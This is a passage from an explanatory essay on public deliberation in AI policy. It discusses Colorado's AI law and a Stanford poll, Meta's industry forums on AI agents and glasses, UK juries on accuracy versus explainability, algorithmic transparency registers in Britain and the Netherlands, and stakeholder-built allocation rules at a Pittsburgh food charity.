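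The estimated effect of deliberation can be even less certain, because it combines the errors of two groups. If 20 per cent of the Colorado participants switched to supporting a rule and 10 per cent switched away, while 10 per cent of the control group switched each way, the estimated effect would be a gain of 10 points, with a margin of error of about 18. Deliberation might have raised support a great deal or slightly reduced it. With the same pattern in the national sample, the margin would be about 9 points, just small enough to rule out an effect of zero.

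An ordinary survey can be much more precise. The *Colorado 2026 AI & Data Center Opinion Survey* (Flaherty, 2026) reports that 66 per cent of 1,389 Colorado voters viewed AI unfavourably. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points on this answer, against 13 points for a sample of 52. However, knowing precisely how many voters dislike AI would not help a legislator decide whether a landlord should have to explain a rejected application, which requires some knowledge of how landlords use software. Stanford's national sample was a reasonable compromise between size and depth, but its Colorado sample was too small to show whether the state differed from the country, unless the difference was large.

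Around the time of the poll, Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the original law reluctantly, convened a working group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to replace it. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* describes the agreement they announced five months later as the end of a two-year stalemate. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who later sponsored the replacement, wanted consumers to know about a decision and have a chance to correct it (Birkeland, 2026, *AI policy group makes recommendations*).

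The legislature passed the replacement in May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), a law firm briefing, attributes the change to industry criticism, the working group's negotiations and federal pressure, including a lawsuit. It does not mention the poll. The replacement drops the requirements that companies assess a system's impact before using it, keep a written risk policy and review the system's performance each year. It also drops the separate duty to avoid discrimination by algorithms, although the state's existing discrimination laws still apply.

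Individual rights fared better. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company must tell people that it uses such a system in a decision about them. If the outcome goes against them, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. They can then ask the company to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the case.

The law requires the reviewer to have the authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the underlying evidence and not default to the system's output. But companies have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights. The law covers eligibility for public benefits, but it exempts some fraud-prevention technology, and its definition of an adverse outcome concerns refusals, reductions and worse terms. A welfare applicant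 who received the full benefit after software selected them for weeks of questions might therefore have no right to a review.

The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026, however, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override it. The poll's participants had considered a set of proposals, but the legislature soon dropped the most demanding ones. The poll was well timed in principle, because the law could still be changed, but the governor had invited the working group, and not the poll's participants, to negotiate.

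### Forums that technology companies pay for

Meta has used deliberative polls, which it calls Community Forums, more than any other technology company. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a forum on bullying in the metaverse, Meta's name for shared virtual worlds, had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries, and one on generative AI had 1,545 from four countries. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a 2024 forum on AI agents with about 900 participants from five countries and about 1,000 more people in a control group.

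The method spread to other companies in November 2025, when Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Stanford in an Industry-Wide Forum. In it, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated about AI agents. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing, and some of them answered participants' questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to high-risk uses if the agent had safeguards, such as privacy protection or having to get the user's approval before finalising an action.

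Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes acceptance of agents that need final approval as greater openness to agent autonomy. This overstates the change, because requiring approval reduces an agent's autonomy. Someone who rejects an agent that moves money by itself, but accepts one that prepares the transfer and waits for approval, is choosing less delegation for a riskier task. Most respondents to the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues had a similar preference.

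Participants also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred agents that adapt to their culture, as long as the agents ask about their customs rather than guess them from location or language.

Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's account mentions a product that any of the six companies changed as a result. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas" of security, privacy and safeguards. She was citing the views as support for what the company was already doing. If a company changed a default setting without announcing why, outsiders could not tell whether the participants had influenced it. Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, said more companies were joining a second, broader forum planned for later in 2026.

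Meta's own forum on AI glasses, held the same month, produced detailed figures on delegation. It had 319 participants in the United States, and a parallel forum in India had 250, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*. The American participants rated three proposals for how much the glasses should decide about recording. The percentages below show their answers before and after deliberation. The remaining participants placed themselves in the middle.

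| What the glasses do | Support | Oppose | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor constantly and decide alone when to record | 18.2 → 16.0 | 54.7 → 72.7 | 13.3 → 3.9 |
| Work out what to record, then ask the wearer | 41.3 → 46.0 | 29.4 → 32.9 | 14.9 → 4.4 |
| Record only when the wearer says so | 72.5 → 85.5 | 8.5 → 3.4 | 10.0 → 1.9 |

Deliberation increased opposition to recording without the wearer's involvement by 18 points. Support fell by only about 2 points, so most of the shift was among people who had been neutral or had no opinion. Participants did see exceptions, such as glasses that describe the surroundings to a blind wearer without asking each time. Support for the middle proposal rose by almost 5 points, but looking at support alone would be misleading. Opposition also rose as undecided people moved to both sides, and the average rating barely changed (5.57 before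 and 5.61 after).

The share of participants who thought workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there rose from 63 to 80 per cent. By the end, 84 per cent wanted people to decide for themselves in private settings. Few participants wanted the AI assistant to set the rules anywhere.

These figures are raw changes, not effects as the formula defines them. The control group answered both surveys and closely matched the participants in age, gender, education and where they lived. But Stanford's report compares the groups' opinions only before the event, so a reader cannot subtract the control group's change. That month's news alone probably doesn't explain an 18-point rise in opposition, but it could easily explain a 5-point rise in support.

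Deliberation narrowed some differences between groups and widened others. Opinions differed significantly between urban, suburban and rural participants on ten proposals before the event and on two afterwards. Significant differences by education rose from one proposal to seven, though tests between particular pairs of groups found nothing significant. By contrast, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who used chatbots and people who did not moved closer together in Meta's first forum on generative AI.

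### Objections to sponsored deliberation

Critics of these events worry more about who chooses the questions than about the discussions themselves, because a company that chooses them can leave out its most awkward decisions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* announced that companies would collect feedback on questions the AI industry was considering while developing agents, which presumably did not include whether to develop them.

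The forum on glasses shows a subtler form of the problem. Its three proposals about recording let the wearer have no involvement, give permission or give the order, but none gives a say to the person being recorded. Many participants objected to recording people who might not want it, yet anyone mainly concerned about bystanders could express that in the survey only by supporting more control for the wearer. The survey found that 86 per cent want the wearer in control, but we don't know how many would also have wanted the bystander's consent, because the survey did not offer that choice for recording.

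Defenders of the forums can reply that a company knows which decisions it is about to make, so it could act on the answers to its questions. A jury free to discuss anything might spend four days on a matter its sponsor does not control. Participants can also raise their own concerns, as they did about bystanders and, in the RSA's jury, about jobs. But the report presents such concerns as quotations, while it gives the sponsor's proposals percentages, which are easier to cite in a meeting. Organisers could answer much of the objection by letting participants use an early session to add proposals to the final survey.

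Briefings may influence people's answers even if the question is fair. Stanford asked people in three years of Meta's forums whether AI had positive effects on their lives. In all ten national samples, the share who said yes rose after deliberation, by between 1.1 percentage points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban also cite earlier research finding that deliberative polls can increase optimism about AI. Such an increase would benefit an AI company such as Meta. In the forum on glasses, 20 per cent of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

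One innocent explanation is that people who know little about a technology may fear it more than its record justifies, so an honest briefing would make them more positive. The American participants in 2025 also became stricter about what glasses may do alone, and the share who wanted no rules for using them in public fell from 36 to 24 per cent. A briefing written to sell glasses would be unlikely to produce those results. Nor did the rise in optimism fully offset the decline in the national mood. The share of American participants who saw positive effects from AI was 50 per cent before the 2023 forum and 38 per cent before the 2025 forum, and it rose to only 47 per cent after the 2025 deliberation.

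However, there is some reason for caution about what participants learned. The share who could identify a correct description of "frontier AI", the industry's term for the most advanced systems, rose from 51 to 79 per cent, but the share who answered correctly about what kind of data language models use rose only from 12 to 13 per cent. Participants learned more of the industry's vocabulary but not much more about how its products work. Someone who can define a hallucination, a language model's confident false statement, may still not be able to judge how often to expect one.

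An advisory committee can remove an obviously slanted claim from a briefing, but it cannot measure how much the remaining text changes participants' views. The control group doesn't help, because its members read no briefing. Organisers could measure the effect by randomly assigning participants one of two briefings, written by people who disagree, and comparing the results. If both groups reached similar views, the framing objection would be much weaker. The same researchers also tend to design, run and evaluate these events. James Fishkin and Alice Siu of the Stanford lab, for example, both contributed to the analysis by Chang and colleagues. It would therefore be better still if someone else did the comparison.

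A third complaint is that hardly anyone takes part. Even a large poll reaches a tiny fraction of the people who will use a product or be affected by it, and those who finish may not be typical. In *Deliberating AI in India*, Serban reports a baseline survey of 1,068 people, of whom 570 went into the participant and control groups. Only 271 people completed the survey after deliberation. People who find online discussion tiresome or distrust the exercise are more likely to drop out, and participants' favourable ratings of these events leave out anyone who quit.

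Advocates answer that a small sample can represent a large population, as in an opinion poll, and that software may soon let many more people deliberate. In 2004, Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin proposed that the whole United States hold face-to-face discussions a few weeks before a national election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* concedes that this would be a massive undertaking, but argues that an automated moderator, if it works well, makes wide participation more realistic. Others doubt that automated deliberation offers the same benefits. In *New Paper*, a newsletter on citizens' assemblies, demnext summarises the argument that people develop skills such as reasoning and self-reflection through the friction of these meetings. Too much automation could make the process smoother but leave participants with less practice in democracy. Meanwhile, face-to-face events continue at their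 usual size. In September 2026, 40 Utah residents discussed AI policy in a citizens' assembly that aimed to connect them with policymakers, according to KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026).

A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if everyone had the briefing and the discussion, but nearly everyone outside the poll has had neither, and a larger sample would not change that. If Meta had set its glasses to suit its participants after deliberation, it would have followed the considered opinion of 319 people, which was 18 points more hostile to constant recording than their first answers. Customers who had never thought about the matter might find the restriction annoying. For the population test, a company has to say beforehand whether it wants to match the public's present opinion or its informed one, since the same product could pass one version and fail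 the other.

The sponsor also has to say what it will do with the answer. The RSA warns that ignoring the results of a public dialogue could damage trust instead of building it. A sponsor could promise in advance to reply publicly to each recommendation, saying either what it had changed or why it had refused. It would keep the right to decide, and outsiders could then apply the request test, which they cannot do for the RSA's jury or the Industry-Wide Forum.

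## Deciding how much a system must disclose and explain

The RSA's jurors wanted a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they did not have to weigh it against anything else. If the most accurate software is also the hardest to explain, a hospital or benefits office that requires explanations will make more mistakes. An office also has to decide whom to tell about a system, when, and in how much detail. In Britain, two citizens' juries have weighed explanations against accuracy, and a series of public workshops helped to design the record that government departments must publish about their software.

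### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

In February 2019, juries in Coventry and Manchester, each with 18 members, spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned them jointly with a publicly funded research centre on patient safety. The fullest account is *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021).

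The organisers advertised mainly on a job website and paid each juror £500 plus expenses. They chose 36 people from 451 applicants, roughly matching the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with full automation. Nearly all the jurors had answered an advertisement, although the Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped design and run the juries, describes the recruitment as random selection.

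For the first two days, jurors learned about AI and data protection law, then heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanation. They spent the next two days on four scenarios: diagnosing a stroke, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding whether someone accused of a minor offence should face a charge or join a rehabilitation programme. In each, they had a choice of three systems:

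- System A, an expert system, was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, was as accurate as a human expert. People could find out which factors mattered but not how they mattered.
- System C, a deep learning system, was more accurate than a human expert and gave no explanation.

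Jurors discussed the systems in small groups and voted anonymously. They also rated how important it was for the person concerned to receive an explanation.

| Scenario | Votes for A (full explanation) | Votes for B (partial explanation) | Votes for C (no explanation) | Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
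| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the health scenarios, jurors thought the right diagnosis or the best match mattered far more than the reasons for it. One said of the kidney patient, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Another pointed out that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Jurors still expected a doctor to tell the patient the decision about a kidney and answer questions. Some worried that doctors would lose their skills, and some asked who would be responsible if a wrong diagnosis killed someone.

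In recruitment, jurors valued explanations because rejected applicants could use them to do better next time and employers could use them to find bias. They cared less about accuracy because they doubted that any job had a single best candidate. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could start a conversation with the offender about what to change. Some doubted that software could predict reoffending at all, and one thought accuracy mattered less because the data were "so subjective anyway".

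These comments suggest that jurors did not take every accuracy figure at face value. Doctors can usually find out whether a patient had a stroke, but an employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Someone who doubts that "more accurate" means much in recruitment would see little loss in choosing the system that provides explanations.

The same 36 people voted in every scenario, so the large difference between health and the other fields did not come from having different jurors, but it may reflect the different witnesses they heard. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supports people after strokes. In the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. The recruitment result is also less certain because the two juries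 heard the same evidence but voted differently. Manchester's jurors gave each system six votes, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose System B.

A later experiment makes it less likely that the witnesses caused the whole difference. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose a system as if they were responsible for putting it into use. Participants favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law, even though they had not heard from a patient. It made no difference whether they would have to justify their choice, or whether performance was described as a rate of errors or of correct answers.

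Van der Veer's group concludes that a universal right to an explanation might go against what people want, and that rules should vary by field. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, drew on the juries in their guidance, which recommends that organisations consider the context when they explain decisions. These juries were therefore put to clearer use than the RSA's, although the guidance is only advisory.

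### A second reading of the votes

McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reinterprets the juries using the concept of ambivalence, or holding conflicting views at the same time. McGrath accepts that the official report shows clear preferences for accuracy in some settings, but adds other measures, considers different forms of explanation and argues that the findings could have been different.

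The published votes suggest that some jurors were ambivalent. In the kidney scenario, 33 of the 36 jurors chose the system that explains nothing, yet 13 said it was very or fairly important for a person to receive an explanation. At least ten jurors must have done both, since 33 + 13 − 36 = 10. In criminal justice, 26 jurors called an explanation important, but 21 of the 36 voted for a system that gave only a partial one or none, so at least 11 did both.

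In the kidney vote, those ten jurors were counted as favouring accuracy over explanation. They may have wanted both and given up the explanation only because no available system combined it with the best match. Explanation in the scenarios was also a property of the software. A hospital could tell a patient which medical facts it considers, how often its matches succeed and how to ask for a review, even if it could not trace the software's calculations. If jurors had been able to add this information to System C, some of the conflict might have disappeared.

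### Whether the trade-off still holds

The organisers set the accuracy of the three systems to give jurors a clear choice, not to reproduce the performance of real software. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a relatively simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one, in which case nobody has to choose. They suggest that developers of medical software could run a simple model alongside a complex one and show users both results.

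Whether a system must be less accurate to be explainable depends largely on the data. Deep learning has a clear advantage with images such as brain scans, where the useful patterns are hard to write down as rules. With a few dozen facts from a benefits file or a criminal record, a simple model is more likely to match its accuracy. Requiring an explanation may therefore reduce accuracy least in the kinds of decision where the jurors most wanted one. A city told it must accept unexplained decisions should first ask the supplier to test a simple model on the same cases.

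Researchers have also developed techniques that explain a complex model after it has made a decision. Hunsicker and colleagues say these do not fully remove the trade-off, because the explanations need checking and may not reveal how the system works in general. Language models make this problem easier to overlook because they can write a fluent reason for almost any decision, whether or not it describes what led to that decision. This gives an applicant an explanation in the everyday sense, but the office may know no more about the decision than it would with System C.

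Jurors who saw only the accuracy of each system also could not take into account the mistakes that an explanation lets people correct. Suppose the welfare office can choose between two systems, each of which selects 500 applications. The unexplained system finds 240 unlawful claims and causes 260 needless investigations, while the explainable one finds 220 and causes 280. But if the office tells each selected applicant why they were selected, 30 of those 280 might show, before an investigator starts work, that a record was out of date. That would leave 250 needless investigations, 10 fewer than with the unexplained system, though the office would still find 20 fewer unlawful claims.

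There are reasons to explain a decision even if the explanation corrects no mistakes. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, connects explanation to procedural justice, the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision. Someone who holds that view could accept that System C makes fewer mistakes and still think the police owe an accused person reasons.

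### How public workshops shaped the UK record

Besides explanations of individual decisions, the public needs to know which systems the government uses. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing a tool, why an organisation uses it and how it affects decisions. The government publishes completed records on its website.

Open Government Partnership's *Strengthening Algorithmic Transparency in the United Kingdom*, written by an official who worked on the UK's algorithmic transparency template, describes how the template was developed. Officials first asked academics and civil society groups what they wanted the government to publish, then asked colleagues across government which of this information departments already collected and could release. They consulted the public only after drawing up a shortlist, so ordinary participants had more influence over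 the order and presentation of the information than over what was available.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021) explains that officials chose workshops over a survey because many respondents would have been ranking information about something they had never heard of. The Centre, a government advisory body, had found in 2020 that 38 per cent of the public did not know that organisations used algorithms to support decisions based on personal data.

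For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), the research company BritainThinks recruited 36 people, of whom 32 finished. They took part in online discussions and video groups of six over about a month in spring 2021. They considered cameras that check whether drivers have paid for parking, software that decides where to send police officers, and software that scores video interviews for public sector jobs. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average trust was 7.5 for parking, 4.7 for policing and 3.9 for recruitment.

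Partway through, participants ranked nine kinds of information. In the final phase, they designed sample notices with the moderators, and the order changed.

| Information | Average score in the ranking (highest possible 9) | Final place out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | 7.21 | 1 |
| Why the organisation uses it | 7.18 | 2 |
| Risks | 5.82 | 7 |
| Who is affected | 5.70 | 8 |
| Data | 5.12 | 5, with privacy now separate in 4th place |
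| Whom to contact | 4.42 | 3 |
| Who is responsible | 3.88 | 6 |
| Technical details | 3.52 | 10 |
| Suppliers and contracts | 2.15 | 9 |

Participants gave contact details higher priority once they imagined having a problem with a parking ticket or a job application. Information about risks fell in priority because some participants wanted it while others thought it would frighten people needlessly. One woman, whose trust in the policing system fell from 7 to 5 during the research, expected a list of risks to cause "upset and protest". An operator would also prefer to avoid protest, so officials had reason to be careful about treating this result as simply a preference for shorter disclosures.

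The low rank of technical details is also misleading because that category included the system's accuracy and how often it fails. Earlier in the workshops, participants had asked for evidence from trials that the systems worked, which is much the same information described more appealingly. If BritainThinks had listed "how often it gets things wrong" separately, that item might have ranked much higher.

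Participants settled on two tiers of information. The first would briefly tell people what the system does, why the organisation uses it and where to ask questions. The second would hold everything else for anyone who wanted it. Participants expected journalists, researchers and charities to read the second tier on the public's behalf. When asked what mattered most, only 9 per cent chose detailed information for these experts, compared with 38 per cent for simple information for the people directly affected. But after working with realistic records, some participants admitted they would probably never read one, and began to think access for experts mattered more than their own.

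The government adopted the two tiers. The template opened with a short explanation and instructions for finding out more, followed by five groups of details: who is responsible, what the tool is for and how it works, how it affects decisions, what data it uses, and its risks and impact assessments. Version 4, released in May 2025, has clearer prompts, separates the data used to develop a model from the data it uses in operation, and is better suited to language models and other ready-made tools.

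The participants had also asked for the first tier to reach people without their having to look for it. They wanted a sign at the car park entrance, a notice in the job advertisement followed by an email about how the software had assessed the application, and leaflets and radio announcements about policing. In the template, the first tier became the opening of an online record, which met their request for the content of the notice but not for its delivery. BritainThinks had warned that publishing information was unlikely by itself to do much for public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look for it.

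### Legal status and uptake

CDEI originally recommended a transparency duty for all public sector organisations that use algorithms in significant decisions about individuals, according to the government's introduction to the BritainThinks report. The present duty is narrower and rests on government policy rather than an Act of Parliament. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central departments and certain arm's-length bodies, which carry out public functions at some distance from ministers, to publish records for the tools it covers. Councils and other public bodies may do so voluntarily.

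The duty covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions with a public effect. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows organisations to withhold information that might endanger people, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help someone cheat the system. Some of the workshop participants had wanted such an exception for policing because they feared criminals would use the data to avoid patrols.

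Uptake was slow until the government began to require records. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. They cover tools as different as the supercomputer that produces weather forecasts, a system that pays energy rebates without an application, and a London council's software for finding tenants who are behind on their rent. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many of the systems that make decisions about people are on record.

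Departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified by that March. But departments identify their own tools, so outsiders cannot tell which ones they missed. The target also did not cover arm's-length bodies. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of whether the records improve public understanding and trust, but gives no results.

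A duty to publish information does not guarantee that anyone can use the information. Since February 2025, Australia has required government bodies to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, researchers found that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little meaningful information (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

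### What outsiders found missing from a register entry

The British records form an algorithm register, a public catalogue of the automated systems an authority uses. The Dutch national register is meant to help citizens, their advocates, journalists and supervisory bodies check on the government, and some Dutch cities keep their own registers. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined whether an entry gives outsiders enough information for such checks by asking people to draw a system from what one city had published about it.

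The system, Avola, helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits by applying rules taken from the law. Like the juries' System A, it uses written rules, so the complexity of deep learning cannot explain any secrecy about it. The register classes Avola as high risk and lists the data it uses, the laws it applies and the ways to complain. According to the entry, a caseworker makes the final decision, and the city has assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights.

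Eight people contributed: four municipal staff, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman, which mediates between residents and the city, and two people from civil society organisations. The study had five stages:

1. The researchers interviewed the municipal staff about Avola and the register.
2. They drew a preliminary map of the software, the people around it and the bodies that oversee it.
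3. The ombudsman's staff and the civil society participants read the entry and suggested improvements.
4. In two three-hour workshops, one for city staff and one for outsiders, six of the eight added to large printed copies of the map. They worked alone for 40 minutes with a sheet of 11 questions, then compared their maps.
5. The researchers combined the six maps and used a method from safety engineering to work out how the arrangement could fail.

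That method starts with the losses to prevent, such as wrongly refusing someone benefits. Analysts then diagram who controls what and who reports to whom, look for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and write scenarios in which those actions lead to a loss.

Participants added different things to the maps depending on their work. City staff filled in the political hierarchy, including the aldermen who commission Avola and rely on the risk assessments when deciding whether to approve it. The civil society participants asked who had carried out those assessments, when, and for which version of the software, since the entry recorded only that they had taken place. They also added bodies outside the city government that people could complain to, including the data protection authority and the courts. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them said the register gave "the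 illusion of explanatory power", and another observed that the meeting between caseworker and citizen was the only human connection on the map.

The scenarios show how these gaps could combine. Suppose an official database is out of date, so Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts and recommends refusing an application. The caseworker agrees, trusting software that simply "implements the law". The applicant complains, but the city handles each complaint separately, so nobody notices that others have had the same problem. An ombudsman investigates and receives a document that mentions "legal tests" without describing them. A civil society group considers going to court but has no error figures as evidence.

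This sequence of events is possible, but the researchers did not observe it, and they found no evidence of rights violations in the city's assessment. Some of the most useful information came from internal documents rather than the workshops. When asked how it measured errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, which the participants could not have learned from the register. The study also included no welfare applicants or caseworkers, so it shows what people who help applicants would look for, not what applicants themselves would want.

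De Troya and colleagues propose that cities involve ombudsmen, civil society groups, journalists and researchers in deciding what registers contain, in addition to consulting the general public. The gaps suggest adding the assessments' findings, dates and participants, error rates, what happens to complaints, and routes for appeal outside the city. Some of this would be expensive. A longer form would not have helped the city complete its own assessment properly, because it lacked the staff or expertise to do so.

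### Information that people can act on

Participants in the British workshops expected to look up a system only if they had a problem with it. The outsiders in the Dutch study read an entry closely, but it left them with more questions than answers. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that disclosure is meaningful only if an organisation can produce the information, the information connects with people's lives, and it gives them some way to act. They say that much work on explaining AI concentrates on how the model works internally and leaves people unable to change anything.

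One of their examples comes from Mechanical Turk, where Lubars and Tan recruited respondents. Workers could not easily discuss employers with each other there, but a separate website, Turkopticon, let them share information about those who behaved badly. This information was simple and concerned their own income, and they could use it to look for better jobs and act together.

Avola's register entry meets the first condition, because the city has produced and published the information. Whether it meets the other two depends on the reader. One reader might be a woman whose application the city refused because of an out-of-date income record.

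| What the entry contains | What she could do with it | What would help her more |
|---|---|---|
| The data sources | Guess which record might be wrong | The income figure used in her case and how to correct it |
| The laws Avola applies | Look them up or show them to an adviser | The particular rule that led to the refusal |
| A statement that a caseworker decides | Ask for the caseworker's reasons | Confirmation that the caseworker checked the facts |
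| The complaints procedure | Complain | What happens to a complaint and where to go next |
| Confirmation that the city did two assessments | Very little | What the assessments found |

The entry relates only loosely to her life because it describes people's data in general, not hers in particular. She can learn from it that she may complain, but it gives her little to put in the complaint. A decision letter containing the first two items in the right-hand column would help her more than a much longer entry. Because Avola follows written rules, the city should be able to produce such a letter without losing accuracy.

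Some information that she cannot use herself is still worth keeping. De Troya and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that filling in a register can make organisations review their systems and the risks, even if the entries are of little use to citizens. Staff can then act on the information before anybody complains. An ombudsman can also use figures that mean little to one applicant, such as the number of refusals that the city later reversed because of wrong data. For Avola, however, the city would first have to start counting its errors.

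## Stakeholders building the decision rule

Juries and workshops state their conclusions in words, which a developer then has to turn into software. Suppose a jury tells a food charity to favour poor neighbourhoods without sending its drivers too far. Someone still has to decide how many extra minutes of driving are acceptable to reach a poorer neighbourhood. In the most ambitious form of co-design, stakeholders set such numbers themselves.

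The best-documented example is 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and caterers and has volunteers drive it to shelters, food pantries and other non-profit organisations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with the charity. Its dispatchers choose a recipient for each donation, and each handles more than 100 donations on a busy day. They tended to pick organisations they had used recently, so 20 per cent of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted software that would save the dispatchers time and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance.

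### Who took part

The researchers worked with 23 participants: six donors, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and all three employees who oversaw the matching. (A couple who volunteered together counted as one.) Fifteen completed every individual session. The other eight, including four of the six donors, left early because their jobs or schedules changed.

The charity's clients, who eat the food, did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that clients seldom know how the food reaches them, so could not easily weigh the effects on drivers and donors, and that the charity had no contact details for them for privacy reasons. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead. Knowing little about deliveries is a poor reason to exclude clients from questions unrelated to driving, such as who goes hungry and what food they can use. The participants also differed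 from people who rely on food pantries. Nearly all were white, and all 16 who answered a background survey had been to college.

### From paired choices to a ranking

The participants built the rule in five steps:

1. The researchers chose eight features from those that stakeholders had mentioned most often in an earlier study, keeping only features with reliable data. They include travel time, the size of the recipient organisation, the poverty rate in its area and the number of weeks since its last donation.
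2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which of the two should get a donation. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature.
3. Participants could also write a rule by hand, awarding points for each feature. Afterwards, 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 pairs to retrain the first model.
4. Participants saw graphs of both models and the cases on which the two disagreed, then picked the one that represented them better.
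5. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the available recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings into one list.

The second step uses a random utility model, which treats a person's opinion of an option as a quantity that varies a little each time they consider it. "Utility" here means how much good the person thinks a donation would do, whoever benefits. For person *i*, the central utility of option *x* is the weighted sum of its features:

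μᵢ(x) = βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + …

The βs are the person's weights. In the Thurstone-Mosteller version, which the researchers used, the utility at any moment comes from a normal distribution around this centre. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the framework's designers, sets the variance for each option at ½. The difference between two options then has a variance of 1, so the probability that the person chooses *x* over *y* is

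P(x over y) = Φ(μᵢ(x) − μᵢ(y))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The program finds the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable.

The fifth step uses the Borda rule, a voting method that gives each option points based on its position in a ranking. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none.

Suppose a bakery has bread to give away and three organisations could take it. Each is rated from 0 to 1 on need and from 0 (an hour's drive) to 1 (next door) on closeness. The dispatcher gives closeness a weight of 3 and need a weight of 1, the manager of a food pantry elsewhere does the reverse, and a volunteer driver gives both a weight of 2. One of the three organisations, a shelter, rates 0.9 on closeness and 0.2 on need, so its score under the dispatcher's weights is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9.

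| Recipient | Closeness | Need | Dispatcher's score | Manager's score | Volunteer's score | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Youth club | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| Church kitchen | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 |

Each recipient is one person's first choice, so counting only first choices would produce a tie. The Borda rule selects the youth club, which nobody ranked last. With hundreds of recipients, a compromise can win without being anyone's favourite. In the real project, the top twelve recommendations often left out the first choice of every stakeholder group, and seven participants asked to see those first choices as well.

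The Borda rule also does not account for how strongly people feel. The volunteer scores the youth club only 0.2 above the shelter, so the model predicts that she would choose it about 58 per cent of the time. The dispatcher scores the shelter 1.7 above the church kitchen and would choose it about 96 per cent of the time. The rule uses only the rankings the models produce, so it treats the volunteer's near-tie as a settled preference.

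### Unequal votes

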